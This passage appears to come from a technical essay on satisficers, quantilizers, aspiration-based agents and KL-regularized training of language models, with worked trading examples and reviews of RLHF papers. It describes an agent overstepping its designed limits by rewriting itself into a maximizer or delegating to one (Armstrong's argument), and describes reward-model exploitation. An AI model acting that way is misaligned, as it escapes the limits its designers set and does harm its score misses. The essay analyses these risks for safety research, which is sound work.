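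The level may have to be adjusted if nobody knows in advance what is attainable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among a few options with unknown average rewards. The agents favor rarely tried options while no option reaches the level, and stick with one that does. If the level is too high, their exploration never settles. The study also examines ways to adjust the level based on what the agents observe.

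A level that rises from one decision to the next is more worrying. Under Simon's principle, the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, as they often are for a powerful agent. If success with a level of 4 leads the trading agent to try 10, its multiplier rises from 10 to 1,000. A designer can keep the bound constant by fixing q, or the number of draws, and letting the level vary.

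### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's post is about a threshold on expected utility, and its conclusion is that a self-improving satisficer has an easy way to reach its level: turn itself into a maximizer. The argument starts from the inequality

E[U | some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | some agent satisfices U].

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Suppose the satisficer has found a strategy that reaches its aspiration level. It could carry out that strategy, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizer and let that maximizer reach the level. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier.

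One commenter objected that an agent whose expected utility already exceeds the level has no reason to change anything. Armstrong replied that this condition often fails, and that an agent permanently content with doing nothing would never accomplish anything. Another commenter observed that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. This is a real exception, and Armstrong's post allows for cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer.

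Someone else asked why the agent would rewrite itself when it could just make the same decisions as a maximizer. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example set on a game show. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. She knows that she will accept the nine, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands.

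The example depends on Sally choosing one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the nine and leave her code alone. She would still behave like a maximizer in this game. But in games where several strategies meet the level, she could choose among them by the same rule as before, so she wouldn't be a maximizer in general.

One commenter also disputed the definitions, arguing that the satisfaction belongs inside the utility function, so the agent would gain nothing by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that such an agent is already a maximizer.

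The argument does show that becoming a maximizer, or building one, will often be among the acceptable options. It doesn't show that the agent will choose it, because the threshold alone doesn't determine the choice. Armstrong gets from one to the other by assuming that the agent prefers whatever is easiest. That is a claim about the order of search, and quite a plausible one for an agent designed to save effort. (Later theorems on power-seeking make a broader case against satisficers.)

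### Does a quantilizer delegate?

MIRI anticipated the objection when it announced Taylor's paper, and replied that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution gives very low probability to handing decisions to a maximizer, the quantilizer will avoid doing so, however much utility the maximizer would deliver.

The reply is correct about the mechanism. A quantilizer has no level to reach, and it gives even a plan that scores extremely well no more probability than γ(a)/q. How much protection this gives depends on how much probability the base distribution puts on plans that delegate. If plans of the form "hand the account to a program that maximizes profit" score higher than everything else, the quantilizer chooses them as often as the cap allows.

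| Base probability of delegating | 0.1-quantilizer delegates | 0.01-quantilizer delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 time in 10 | always |

The first row may be about right if the base distribution describes people who work by hand. It looks optimistic for people who routinely give software a goal and let it find the means. A careful trader today might well do this in more than one of every hundred decisions, and a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks such plans highest would then choose only those plans.

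Frequent delegation needn't break the cost bound. If the traders' programs are mostly harmless, the average hidden cost under γ stays small, and so does the bound. Only harmful delegation has to be rare, but it is hard to know whether it is, because records of people delegating to weak optimizers provide little evidence about what happens when a strong one gets the same instruction.

A satisficer that draws plans from γ and stops at the first acceptable one is protected too. Its distribution is the same as the quantilizer's, so the probability that it delegates is also at most γ(a)/q. Armstrong's argument applies to satisficers that search for the easiest route, while MIRI's reply applies to any agent that samples its options at random from the actions of people who rarely build maximizers.

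### Agents with aspirations instead of utilities

A more recent line of work drops the utility function. The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents whose goals are constraints, called aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* argues that it may be impossible to write down any function of the world that would be safe to maximize, so nobody should build a powerful agent that maximizes one. The simplest version, in *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm*, provably makes the expected value of one quantity equal to a target whenever the target is feasible.

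*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper's aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has a complete model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. At each step it works out which expected totals remain achievable, picks an action fairly freely, and mixes in other actions that bring the expected totals back into the acceptable set. It then updates the aspiration for the next step. The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the user's original acceptable set.

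That guarantee covers the quantities the agent measures, and many policies can satisfy it. If the trading agent aspires to an expected profit of exactly 4, it can take plan C every time, at no hidden cost. It can also take plan A two-thirds of the time and plan D one-third of the time, since ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 10 = 4, but then its expected hidden cost is 333. When the agent measures a single quantity, the algorithm of Dima and colleagues produces mixtures of this kind, balancing a freely chosen action on one side of the target with an action on the other side.

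Dima and colleagues want the designer to use the remaining freedom for safety. They suggest preferring actions that keep the agent from gaining the ability to throw its environment into disorder, and actions close in KL divergence to a default policy learned from people. They also argue, by analogy with quantilizers, that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is true if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones under the distribution the agent samples from. A quantilizer's designer has to defend the same assumption but gets a bound on unmeasured harm, whereas Dima and colleagues present their criteria as heuristics and prove no such bound.

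Aspiration-based algorithms can firmly limit harms the designer can name. For example, if one measured quantity is whether the market crashes, the aspiration can require the probability of a crash to stay below 1%, and the algorithm will enforce this limit to the extent that its world model is accurate. Harms the designer didn't think to measure can still occur. Armstrong's problem also remains. According to a footnote in the project's introduction, an agent might outsource maximization to others, and a rule against this is outside the project's scope.

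### Satisficing with language models

Recent work with language models uses all these ideas, mostly to save computation or to balance several scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of setting a separate level for each aim. Its method, SITAlign, steers a model as it writes, maximizing one learned score, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set levels. The motivating experiment sampled 20 answers per prompt from a small model and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further seemed unnecessary.

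The thresholds relieve some of the pressure on the secondary scores. But the method still maximizes the main score, subject to a KL penalty, and an answer can pass every threshold while doing harm that none of the scores measures. The theoretical results bound how far the method falls short of the best solution to its own optimization problem, but they don't bound the harm that the scores miss.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tries to learn the aspiration level. People who compare a model's answers may also reject all of them, and the reward model uses these rejections to estimate what counts as "good enough" for each prompt. The bar is typically higher for a factual question than for a creative one. The learned level is less arbitrary than Simon's $15,000, but it reflects only what people noticed when they judged the answers, so harm they overlooked won't raise it.

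*BEACON* (2025) is closest to Simon's house sale. It draws answers from a language model one at a time, scores each, and updates its estimate of how good further answers are likely to be. It stops when the expected improvement no longer justifies the computation needed for another sample, and returns the best answer so far. The method is meant to save computation, but if the answers are independent draws from the model, the argument from Wald's identity also applies: for any given prompt, the returned answer's expected hidden cost is at most the model's own multiplied by the average number of samples. This limit loosens as sampling takes less computation, because more samples are then worth drawing.

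Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that satisficing or quantilization is safe enough to justify the performance it loses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that both rules restrict an agent's planning as much on harmless tasks as on dangerous ones. The objection is strongest when the satisficer's level is low or q is large. In the trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer gives up almost 60% of the maximizer's profit, which a developer who didn't know about plan D's hidden cost would find hard to accept.

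## KL-regularized and entropy-regularized control

A quantilizer refuses outright to do most of what a careful human might do. A KL-regularized agent refuses none of it, but pays a penalty for departing from the human's habits. It chooses the policy P that maximizes

Σ P(a) U(a) − β × KL(P‖γ).

When β is very large, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As β shrinks toward 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan γ can produce.

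### The exponential formula

The best policy multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential function of its score:

P*(a) = γ(a) exp[U(a)/β] / Z.

Z is the sum of γ(a) exp[U(a)/β] over all plans, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that P* is best, rearrange the formula to get U(a) = β ln[P*(a)/γ(a)] + β ln Z, and substitute this for U(a) in the objective. The terms in γ cancel, which leaves

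β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*).

Only this divergence depends on P, and it falls to its minimum of 0 when P equals P*, so P* is the best policy.

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) describes the penalty as a price the controller pays for making a system depart from the probabilities it would follow if left alone. In the trading example, the penalty for a plan is β times the logarithm of its density ratio, which is negative when the ratio is below 1. Under the best policy, every plan has the same score after the penalty is subtracted. With β = 2, plan D has a score of 10 and a density ratio of 53, so its penalty is 2 × ln 53 ≈ 7.95 and its net score is 2.05. Plan A has a score of 1 and a ratio of 0.59, so its negative penalty adds 1.05, and its net score is also 2.05.

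For the four plans, the formula gives these probabilities and averages. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected U | KL | Expected c | Expected U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.124 | 0.002 | 1.80 | 0.005 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.426 | 0.416 | 0.154 | 0.005 | 1.92 | 0.02 | 5.1 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 0.295 | 0.389 | 0.262 | 0.053 | 2.65 | 0.30 | 53 | −51 |
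| 1 | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.694 | 7.85 | 4.39 | 694 | −686 |

The jump between the last two rows comes from the exponential. Plan D scores 6 more than plan C, so the formula multiplies the odds of D against C by exp(6/β), which is 20 at β = 2 and 403 at β = 1. D becomes more likely than C once β falls below about 1.3. A designer who lowers β gradually and watches the average profit would see little change for a long time and then a large change.

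The exponential also makes the policy depend on how large the scores are, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. Suppose plan D's proxy utility were 20 instead of 10. The 0.1-quantilizer would still choose it 1% of the time. The KL-regularized agent with β = 2 would choose it 89% of the time instead of 5%, and its expected hidden cost would rise from 53 to 893. This is a serious weakness if errors in the score tend to be large.

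### Entropy regularization

Many algorithms reward an agent for being unpredictable instead of penalizing it for departing from γ. They add βH(P) to the policy's expected score, where H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a) is the policy's entropy. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely, and 0 when the agent always takes the same action.

This is the KL-regularized problem with a uniform base distribution. If there are N options and γ gives each a probability of 1/N, then

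KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) ln[N × P(a)] = ln N − H(P).

Since ln N is constant, penalizing this divergence gives the same policy as rewarding entropy, with action probabilities proportional to exp[U(a)/β]. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) describe divergences as generalizations of entropy.

Changing the base distribution to a uniform one matters a great deal for safety, because a uniform distribution gives the same probability to what a careful trader does every day and what no careful trader would ever do. Over the four plans, it gives plan D a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.001, so the average hidden cost is 250 before the agent optimizes anything. With β = 2, the entropy-regularized agent chooses plan D about 93% of the time.

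A uniform distribution also depends on how the options are listed. If the list contained ten slightly different versions of plan D, together they would have a base probability of 10/13. Under the trader's distribution, the ten versions would share the original 0.001 and nothing would change. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for a base distribution that divides each option's probability among its variants.

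*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) gives an example where even "uniform" is ambiguous. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin on the same road. A uniform distribution over routes gives each a probability of one third, but a driver who chooses uniformly at random at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back from B to A, the driver reaches the junctions in a different order, so the probabilities change.

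A quantilizer has the same problem if its base distribution is uniform. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), for example, analyzes quantilizers of this kind. Over the four plans, a uniform 0.25-quantilizer always takes plan D. Its cost bound still holds, but the bound is 4 × 250 = 1,000. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and using a uniform distribution doesn't answer it, because a uniform distribution gives every plan the same weight.

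### What the penalties were for

In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen (2005) wanted to make it practical to control noisy systems such as robot arms. The usual method divides space and time into a grid, which becomes unmanageably large when the system has many variables. Kappen's controller minimizes the cost of the path plus a penalty on the square of the steering force. If steering is penalized lightly in directions where the noise is strong and heavily where it is weak, taking a logarithm turns a nonlinear equation into a linear one. An engineer can then simulate the uncontrolled system many times, weight each simulated path by exp(−cost/λ), and compute the best control from the weighted average. Here λ, which depends on the noise, corresponds to β, and the uncontrolled system corresponds to γ. *The response field approach to path integral control*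 (2026) still starts from this method.

Kappen's paper doesn't mention KL divergence. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) shows that over a short time step, the squared steering force is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled motion. Todorov's own problems penalize the divergence directly. In the simplest, a controller can bias a fair coin and receives a penalty of 1 whenever it lands heads. The best policy makes heads come up 27% of the time. The controller could rule out heads altogether, but the added divergence penalty would be larger than the heads penalty it avoided.

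The KL penalty makes these problems easy to solve. One application finds shortest paths through a network by charging a fixed amount for every step taken before the destination, with a random walk as the base distribution. The penalty would distort the answer, so Todorov raises the charge per step until the penalty hardly matters. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, this gave every path length correctly after rounding, about five times as fast as a standard method. A penalty meant as a safety limit would not be made negligible in this way. Todorov does count it as a benefit that the controller, like a quantilizer, can never cause a transition with zero probability under the base distribution, but his aim is to exclude physically impossible transitions.

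Later work applied this mathematics to other problems. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which make the controller more or less averse to risk. This risk comes from random variation in costs known to the controller. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models the brain using the KL penalty as the cost of overriding a default policy.

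Ziebart and colleagues used location data from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to infer which road features the drivers liked or disliked and to predict their routes. Many different distributions over routes fit such data equally well. The researchers chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to fit the data. Under this distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The researchers used entropy to choose a model of other people's behavior, whereas in later reinforcement learning algorithms such as soft actor-critic (2018), the agent itself gets a bonus for entropy, largely so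 that it keeps exploring instead of settling early on one way of acting.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, come closest to Simon's concerns. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be eaten, so a theory of good decisions should account for the effort of comparing options. They model this effort on the work needed to push a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which is proportional to −ln p. They then assume that the work of narrowing down a set of options depends only on the probability of what remains, adds up over successive steps, and is greater when what remains is less probable. Only a multiple of −ln p satisfies all three assumptions, and the KL penalty follows from it.

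In this theory, 1/β measures the agent's resources, and a perfectly rational agent has β = 0. The agent falls short of maximizing because its resources are limited. Like Simon's satisficer, it would move toward maximizing if computing took fewer resources.

Two ideas in this literature come closer to Taylor's. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent that examines options in random order is safe from an adversary who arranges them to defeat a fixed search order. This protects the agent's score but nothing the score leaves out. They also discuss the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who use KL divergence to make decisions robust to errors in a model of the world. In that approach, an imaginary opponent distorts the model's probabilities, and the divergence limits the distortion. This guards against uncertainty about how likely various outcomes are, but it assumes the agent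 can score each outcome correctly, and the penalty restrains the opponent instead of the agent's policy.

Kappen, Todorov, Ortega and Braun all treat the agent's utility function as correct, so none of them introduced a penalty on the agent's policy to limit harm that the utility function misses.

### Rejection sampling and random aspiration levels

An agent doesn't need to calculate Z to follow the exponential formula. Ortega and colleagues describe a way to do it by random search:

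1. Set a target U* at least as high as the best score available.
2. Draw a plan a from the base distribution.
3. Accept it with probability exp[(U(a) − U*)/β]. Otherwise, draw again.

The agent draws and accepts plan a with probability γ(a) exp[(U(a) − U*)/β]. The factor exp(−U*/β) is the same for every plan, so the accepted plans have probabilities proportional to γ(a) exp[U(a)/β], as required. With a target of 10 and β = 2, the agent accepts plan D every time it is drawn, C 5% of the time, B 1.8% and A 1.1%.

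Ortega and colleagues call this stochastic satisficing and compare it to looking for a long straw in a large pile. Finding the longest straw means measuring all of them, but anyone can judge whether a single straw is long enough without looking at the rest. Several searchers can therefore work in parallel. The effort depends on how common long straws are, not on the size of the pile.

The connection with quantilization is clearest if we treat the random acceptance as the result of a random aspiration level. Before looking at each plan, the agent sets its level at U* minus a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean β. Plan a reaches this level with probability exp[(U(a) − U*)/β], which is the acceptance probability in step 3. If the agent instead keeps one fixed level for all plans, it is a quantilizer.

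The agent can also reach the exponential policy by choosing a level at random once, at the start, and keeping it for the whole search. In the example with β = 2, the levels would need these probabilities:

| Aspiration level | Equivalent quantilizer | Probability of this level | Contribution to expected c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 1 | 0.591 | 0.6 |
| 2 | q = 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.4 |
| 4 | q = 0.1 | 0.167 | 1.7 |
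| 10 | q = 0.001 | 0.051 | 50.5 |

The KL-regularized agent thus behaves like a quantilizer that picks its q at random. More than half the time it imitates the trader, and about one time in twenty it accepts only the highest possible score. Those cases account for 95% of its expected hidden cost. Its KL divergence of 0.30 looks modest because it is an average over frequent imitation and rare maximizing.

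Rejection sampling takes 53 draws on average at β = 2, which is also the density ratio of plan D. By the argument from Wald's identity, a plan's density ratio can't exceed the average number of draws, so no stopping rule can give plan D a ratio of 53 with fewer than 53 draws on average. A satisficer with a fixed level of 4 takes 10 draws on average and gets an expected proxy utility of 4.06, compared with 2.65 for rejection sampling.

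The KL-regularized agent makes 53 draws on average, even though its KL divergence is small. Ortega and colleagues derive an equation that explains why. The logarithm of the average number of draws, ln 53 = 3.97, is the sum of two terms: the KL divergence, 0.30, and the average amount by which accepted plans fall short of the target, divided by β, 3.67. The KL divergence therefore measures only a small part of the search. For a quantilizer whose cutoff falls exactly between two scores, the second term is 0 because the agent accepts every plan that reaches the cutoff, so its KL divergence equals the logarithm of the average number of draws.

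### Bits of choice

A quantilizer of this kind needs 1/q draws on average, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.30 nats at q = 0.1. This also follows from the definition of KL divergence, because every plan the quantilizer takes has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. If the cutoff falls within a plan or a group of tied plans, some ratios are lower and so is the divergence. In the example, it is 2.45 nats at q = 0.01, compared with ln 100 = 4.61.

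A KL-regularized agent gets more expected proxy utility than a quantilizer with the same divergence. With β at about 1.215, both have a divergence of 2.30, and the KL-regularized agent's expected proxy utility is 5.55, compared with the quantilizer's 4.06. But the KL-regularized agent chooses plan D 39% of the time, so its expected hidden cost is 389, compared with the quantilizer's 10.

For each plan, we can compare the agent's probability of taking it with the base distribution's by taking log₂ of their ratio. The KL divergence in bits is the average of this log ratio over the plans the agent takes. For the quantilizer, the log ratio is log₂(1/q) for every plan it takes, or 3.3 bits at q = 0.1. For the KL-regularized agent with β = 2, it averages only 0.43 bits, about the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.74, but it is 5.7 bits for plan D.

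This way of counting has led to the objection that a q-quantilizer is really a maximizer that may use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. Suppose a maximizer chooses the best of all strategies it can write down in n bits. If the base distribution gives each such strategy a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well, because the maximizer's choice alone has enough probability to fill the top fraction q, leaving no room for anything worse. Conversely, in a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, one from the top fraction q will almost certainly appear within a few multiples of 1/q entries. Stating its position takes little more than log₂(1/q) bits, so a maximizer with that many bits can do at least as well as a typical quantilizer. On this view, any doubt that limiting an AI's output would make it safe also applies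 to quantilization.

The argument is roughly right about scores, given its assumption about the base distribution, but it doesn't establish that the two agents are equally dangerous. The first half of the argument holds only if the base distribution favors whatever is short to write down, and people's habits don't favor that. "Hand the account to a program that maximizes profit" is a very short instruction, so a maximizer with a small budget of bits could well choose it. A quantilizer based on traders who almost never do this would almost never do it either. In the second half, the maximizer can pick out a good strategy by its place in the list, but it has no reason to do so if a short instruction in some other language scores higher.

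The number of bits needed to select a plan depends on the code used to count them. The quantilizer's bits measure selection relative to what a careful human might do, so reliably selecting a plan that such a human would choose once in a billion times takes 30 bits. A 0.01-quantilizer has 6.6 bits and chooses that plan at most once in ten million times. The objection is stronger when harm is less rare. For example, Plan D has a base probability of one in a thousand, so ten bits are enough to choose it every time.

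## The KL penalty in training language models from human feedback

Developers apply the KL-regularized rule to language models by treating the possible answers to a prompt as the actions. The base distribution, called the reference policy, is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy utility comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained on human judgements.

### Scoring an answer token by token

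Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in up to 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. They started from a model that imitated human summaries. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the reward model learned scores whose difference predicts the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. The researchers then trained the summarizer to maximize

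r(x, y) − β ln[P(y|x)/γ(y|x)],

where x is the post, y the summary and r the reward model's score. P is the model in training, and γ is the frozen reference policy. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the second term is β times the KL divergence.

There are too many possible summaries to sum over, so the trainer estimates the divergence from samples. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token. The trainer runs both models on the sampled text, subtracts the reference model's log probability from the trained model's at each token, and subtracts β times the difference from the reward. The reward model's score is added only at the end, because it applies to the whole summary.

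Small changes in token probabilities compound over a summary. If each of 48 tokens is 10% more likely than under the reference policy, the summary's density ratio is 1.1⁴⁸, or about 97. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.23 when β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. A higher reward offsets the penalty if the predicted chance that a person prefers the summary rises from 50% to 56%. A 0.1-quantilizer could not give any summary a density ratio above 10, however high its score.

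### Why developers added the penalty

The penalty came into use before large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs and then tuned it with hand-written rules of music theory, using a frozen copy of the original network as the reference. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and keep its output varied. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the tuned melodies. The researchers also warned that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". In a second experiment, a model rewarded for drug-like molecules could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added a penalty for chains longer than any in the training data.

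In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the penalty with a learned reward and a version of GPT-2, a large pretrained model. They wanted the penalty to keep the model exploring and to keep its text in the range where the reward model was valid. For story continuation, they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, because they asked labelers to judge only the style. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues again gave exploration and the reward model's validity as reasons for the penalty.

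None of the three papers cites Taylor's work. Jaques and colleagues cite Todorov and Kappen, and the two later papers cite Jaques. But all three express distrust of the score, so their purpose was close to Taylor's. One claim on AI safety forums is that the field arrived at quantilization by accident, because developers added the penalty to keep the output coherent. That is right about the lack of influence and partly right about the motive, but "accident" is too strong given the papers' distrust of the score.

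Taylor trusts the base distribution because its actions do little harm on average, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trusted the reference policy because the reward model had been trained on the kind of text it produces. In some runs, they also collected labels on the language model's output as it changed and retrained the reward model 19 times, so the range of text on which the reward model could be trusted changed too. Their reason is closer to Taylor's second account, in which the estimate is accurate on average under γ. It has a practical advantage, because a developer can test that accuracy by asking people to judge new samples, although this will not detect errors that the judges share. In the summarization task, for example, Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were favoring copied sentences because copying is easy to check.

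A bug in the same project suggests what the penalty can't prevent. While the researchers slept, a coding error trained the model to get low scores instead of high ones, while still training it to write natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The text was fluent, but it was as bad as the reward model could recognize. If one in 10,000 continuations from the reference policy had been explicit, a 0.1-quantilizer using the same reversed score would have produced an explicit one with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

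### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty differently. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The exponential formula for the best KL-regularized policy does the same, with γ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, so training moves the model toward the updated distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes this update modest, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as nearly certain.

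Korbak and colleagues mainly worry about what they call distribution collapse. Without the penalty, the best policy writes the single highest-scoring text every time. They object to this even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because they think a language model should represent a range of possible texts. Under Taylor's argument, a designer with a perfect utility function would have no such reason for caution and could simply maximize it. A critic of the Bayesian view could reply that someone who asks a question usually wants the best answer, and that a developer who wants variety can reward it directly.

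The Bayesian reading does little to protect against a flawed reward, because it assumes the score is accurate. In the trading example with β = 2, plan D's score gives it a likelihood of exp(10/2), or about 148, compared with 7.4 for plan C. Someone who suspected that very high scores usually come from errors would choose a likelihood that levels off as scores rise. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can exploit its mistakes, but they take the reward as given in their analysis.

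They distinguish choosing a target distribution from finding a way to approximate it. One of their targets is for yes-or-no requirements, such as never writing a curse word. It gives unacceptable texts zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. If the requirement is to score in the top fraction q, and the cutoff falls exactly between two scores, this target is the quantilizer. Quantilization and KL-regularized control are therefore both Bayesian updates of the same prior. The quantilizer counts only whether an answer reaches the cutoff, so a score far above it is no stronger evidence than one that just reaches it.

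### Incorrect implementations

A program can appear to include the KL penalty without applying it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the common formulas for the penalty. During training, the program samples an answer and adjusts the model to make that answer more or less likely. The correct penalty pushes the answer's probability down with a strength proportional to the logarithm of its density ratio, or up if the logarithm is negative. Subtracting this logarithm from the reward, as Ziegler and Stiennon did, applies the penalty correctly.

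One faulty version of the penalty estimates the KL divergence correctly from samples and then differentiates the estimate directly. Each update then lowers the log-probability of every sampled answer with equal weight, and because probabilities must sum to 1, these effects cancel on average. Liu and colleagues tested this version on a small mathematics model, and the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty.

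GRPO, the training method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, uses a formula that does regularize the model, but with the wrong force:

| Density ratio of the sampled answer | Correct force | Force in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | −6.9 | −999 |
| 1/10 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

The force in GRPO never exceeds 1, so it is weakest relative to the correct force for answers with the largest density ratios, which matter most for hidden cost. According to *kl estimators*, a set of technical notes, the formula actually penalizes the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The swapped version averages the log ratio under the reference policy, so an answer that the reference policy almost never gives hardly affects the average.

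In the trading example with β = 2, the best policy chooses plan D 5% of the time under the intended penalty and 76% of the time under the swapped penalty. The swap raises the expected hidden cost from 53 to 756.

Liu and colleagues recommend either subtracting the log ratio from the reward or using half its square as the penalty, which gives the correct gradient. In their experiments, the squared penalty kept the model closer to the reference policy than GRPO's formula did. They also found that programs often reuse answers sampled from an earlier version of the model without reweighting them, which biases the penalty further.

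### Which recipes still use the penalty

The penalty is still standard when the score comes from a learned reward model. Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, that most implementations of training from human feedback used it as of 2026. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, because runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the reference policy. Developers now generally prefer a small fixed β.

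Practice is different when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, slides from a 2026 course, describes several recipes for training agents that use tools:

- GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement.
- The recipes for the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty and no reference policy.
- The developers of TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward. Their final recipe sets β to zero.

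Lambert argues that automatic checks are much harder to over-optimize than reward models, so developers have less need to keep the model's outputs in the range where the score is reliable. Instability is the more pressing problem in these recipes. One copy of the model generates the attempts while another learns from them, and the two can diverge, especially over long tasks. In TMax, instability was absent below five turns and increased after ten. The newer methods therefore ignore updates on tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This keeps each update small, but both copies can still move far from the original model.

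Automatic checks remove one kind of error, but they don't necessarily prevent harm they don't measure. There is little room for harm when a program verifies the answer to an equation, but a program that runs a coding agent's tests doesn't measure what else the agent did.

For pass-or-fail rewards, even a small penalty would in theory keep every answer's density ratio at or below 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy passes. This is because the exponential formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. For a model that originally solved a tenth of its problems, the cap would be 10. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the p-quantilizer, so the analogy with quantilization is closest in this setting, which is also where developers most often drop the penalty. With β exactly zero, the objective no longer distinguishes between policies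 that always pass, so one that always gives the same rare passing answer is as good as any other.

The same property limits variety. If the reference policy uses one correct method 100 times as often as another, the first stays 100 times as likely. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target distribution itself tends to collapse when regularization is weak and rewards are equal. This qualifies Korbak's claim that the penalty preserves diversity.

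Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference policy. Liu and colleagues contrast DAPO, which drops the penalty to improve performance, with ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference policy with a newer version of the model. These resets let a model keep improving over long training, but they weaken the total penalty. If each round of training reaches the best policy, two rounds with β = 2 and a reset between them give the same result as one round with β = 1. In the trading example, this raises the probability of plan D from 5% to 69%. Similarly, taking the top tenth of a 0.1-quantilizer's choices gives a 0.01-quantilizer. A developer who wants to bound hidden cost has to measure the density ratio against the original trusted distribution, not the latest reference policy.

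### The ideal policy and the trained model

The quantilizer analogy describes the purpose of the penalty better than it describes the models that developers train. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy under Stiennon and colleagues' objective is far closer to a maximizer than to a cautious quantilizer. If one summary scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, but the ideal policy multiplies its odds over the other summary by exp(20), or about 485 million.

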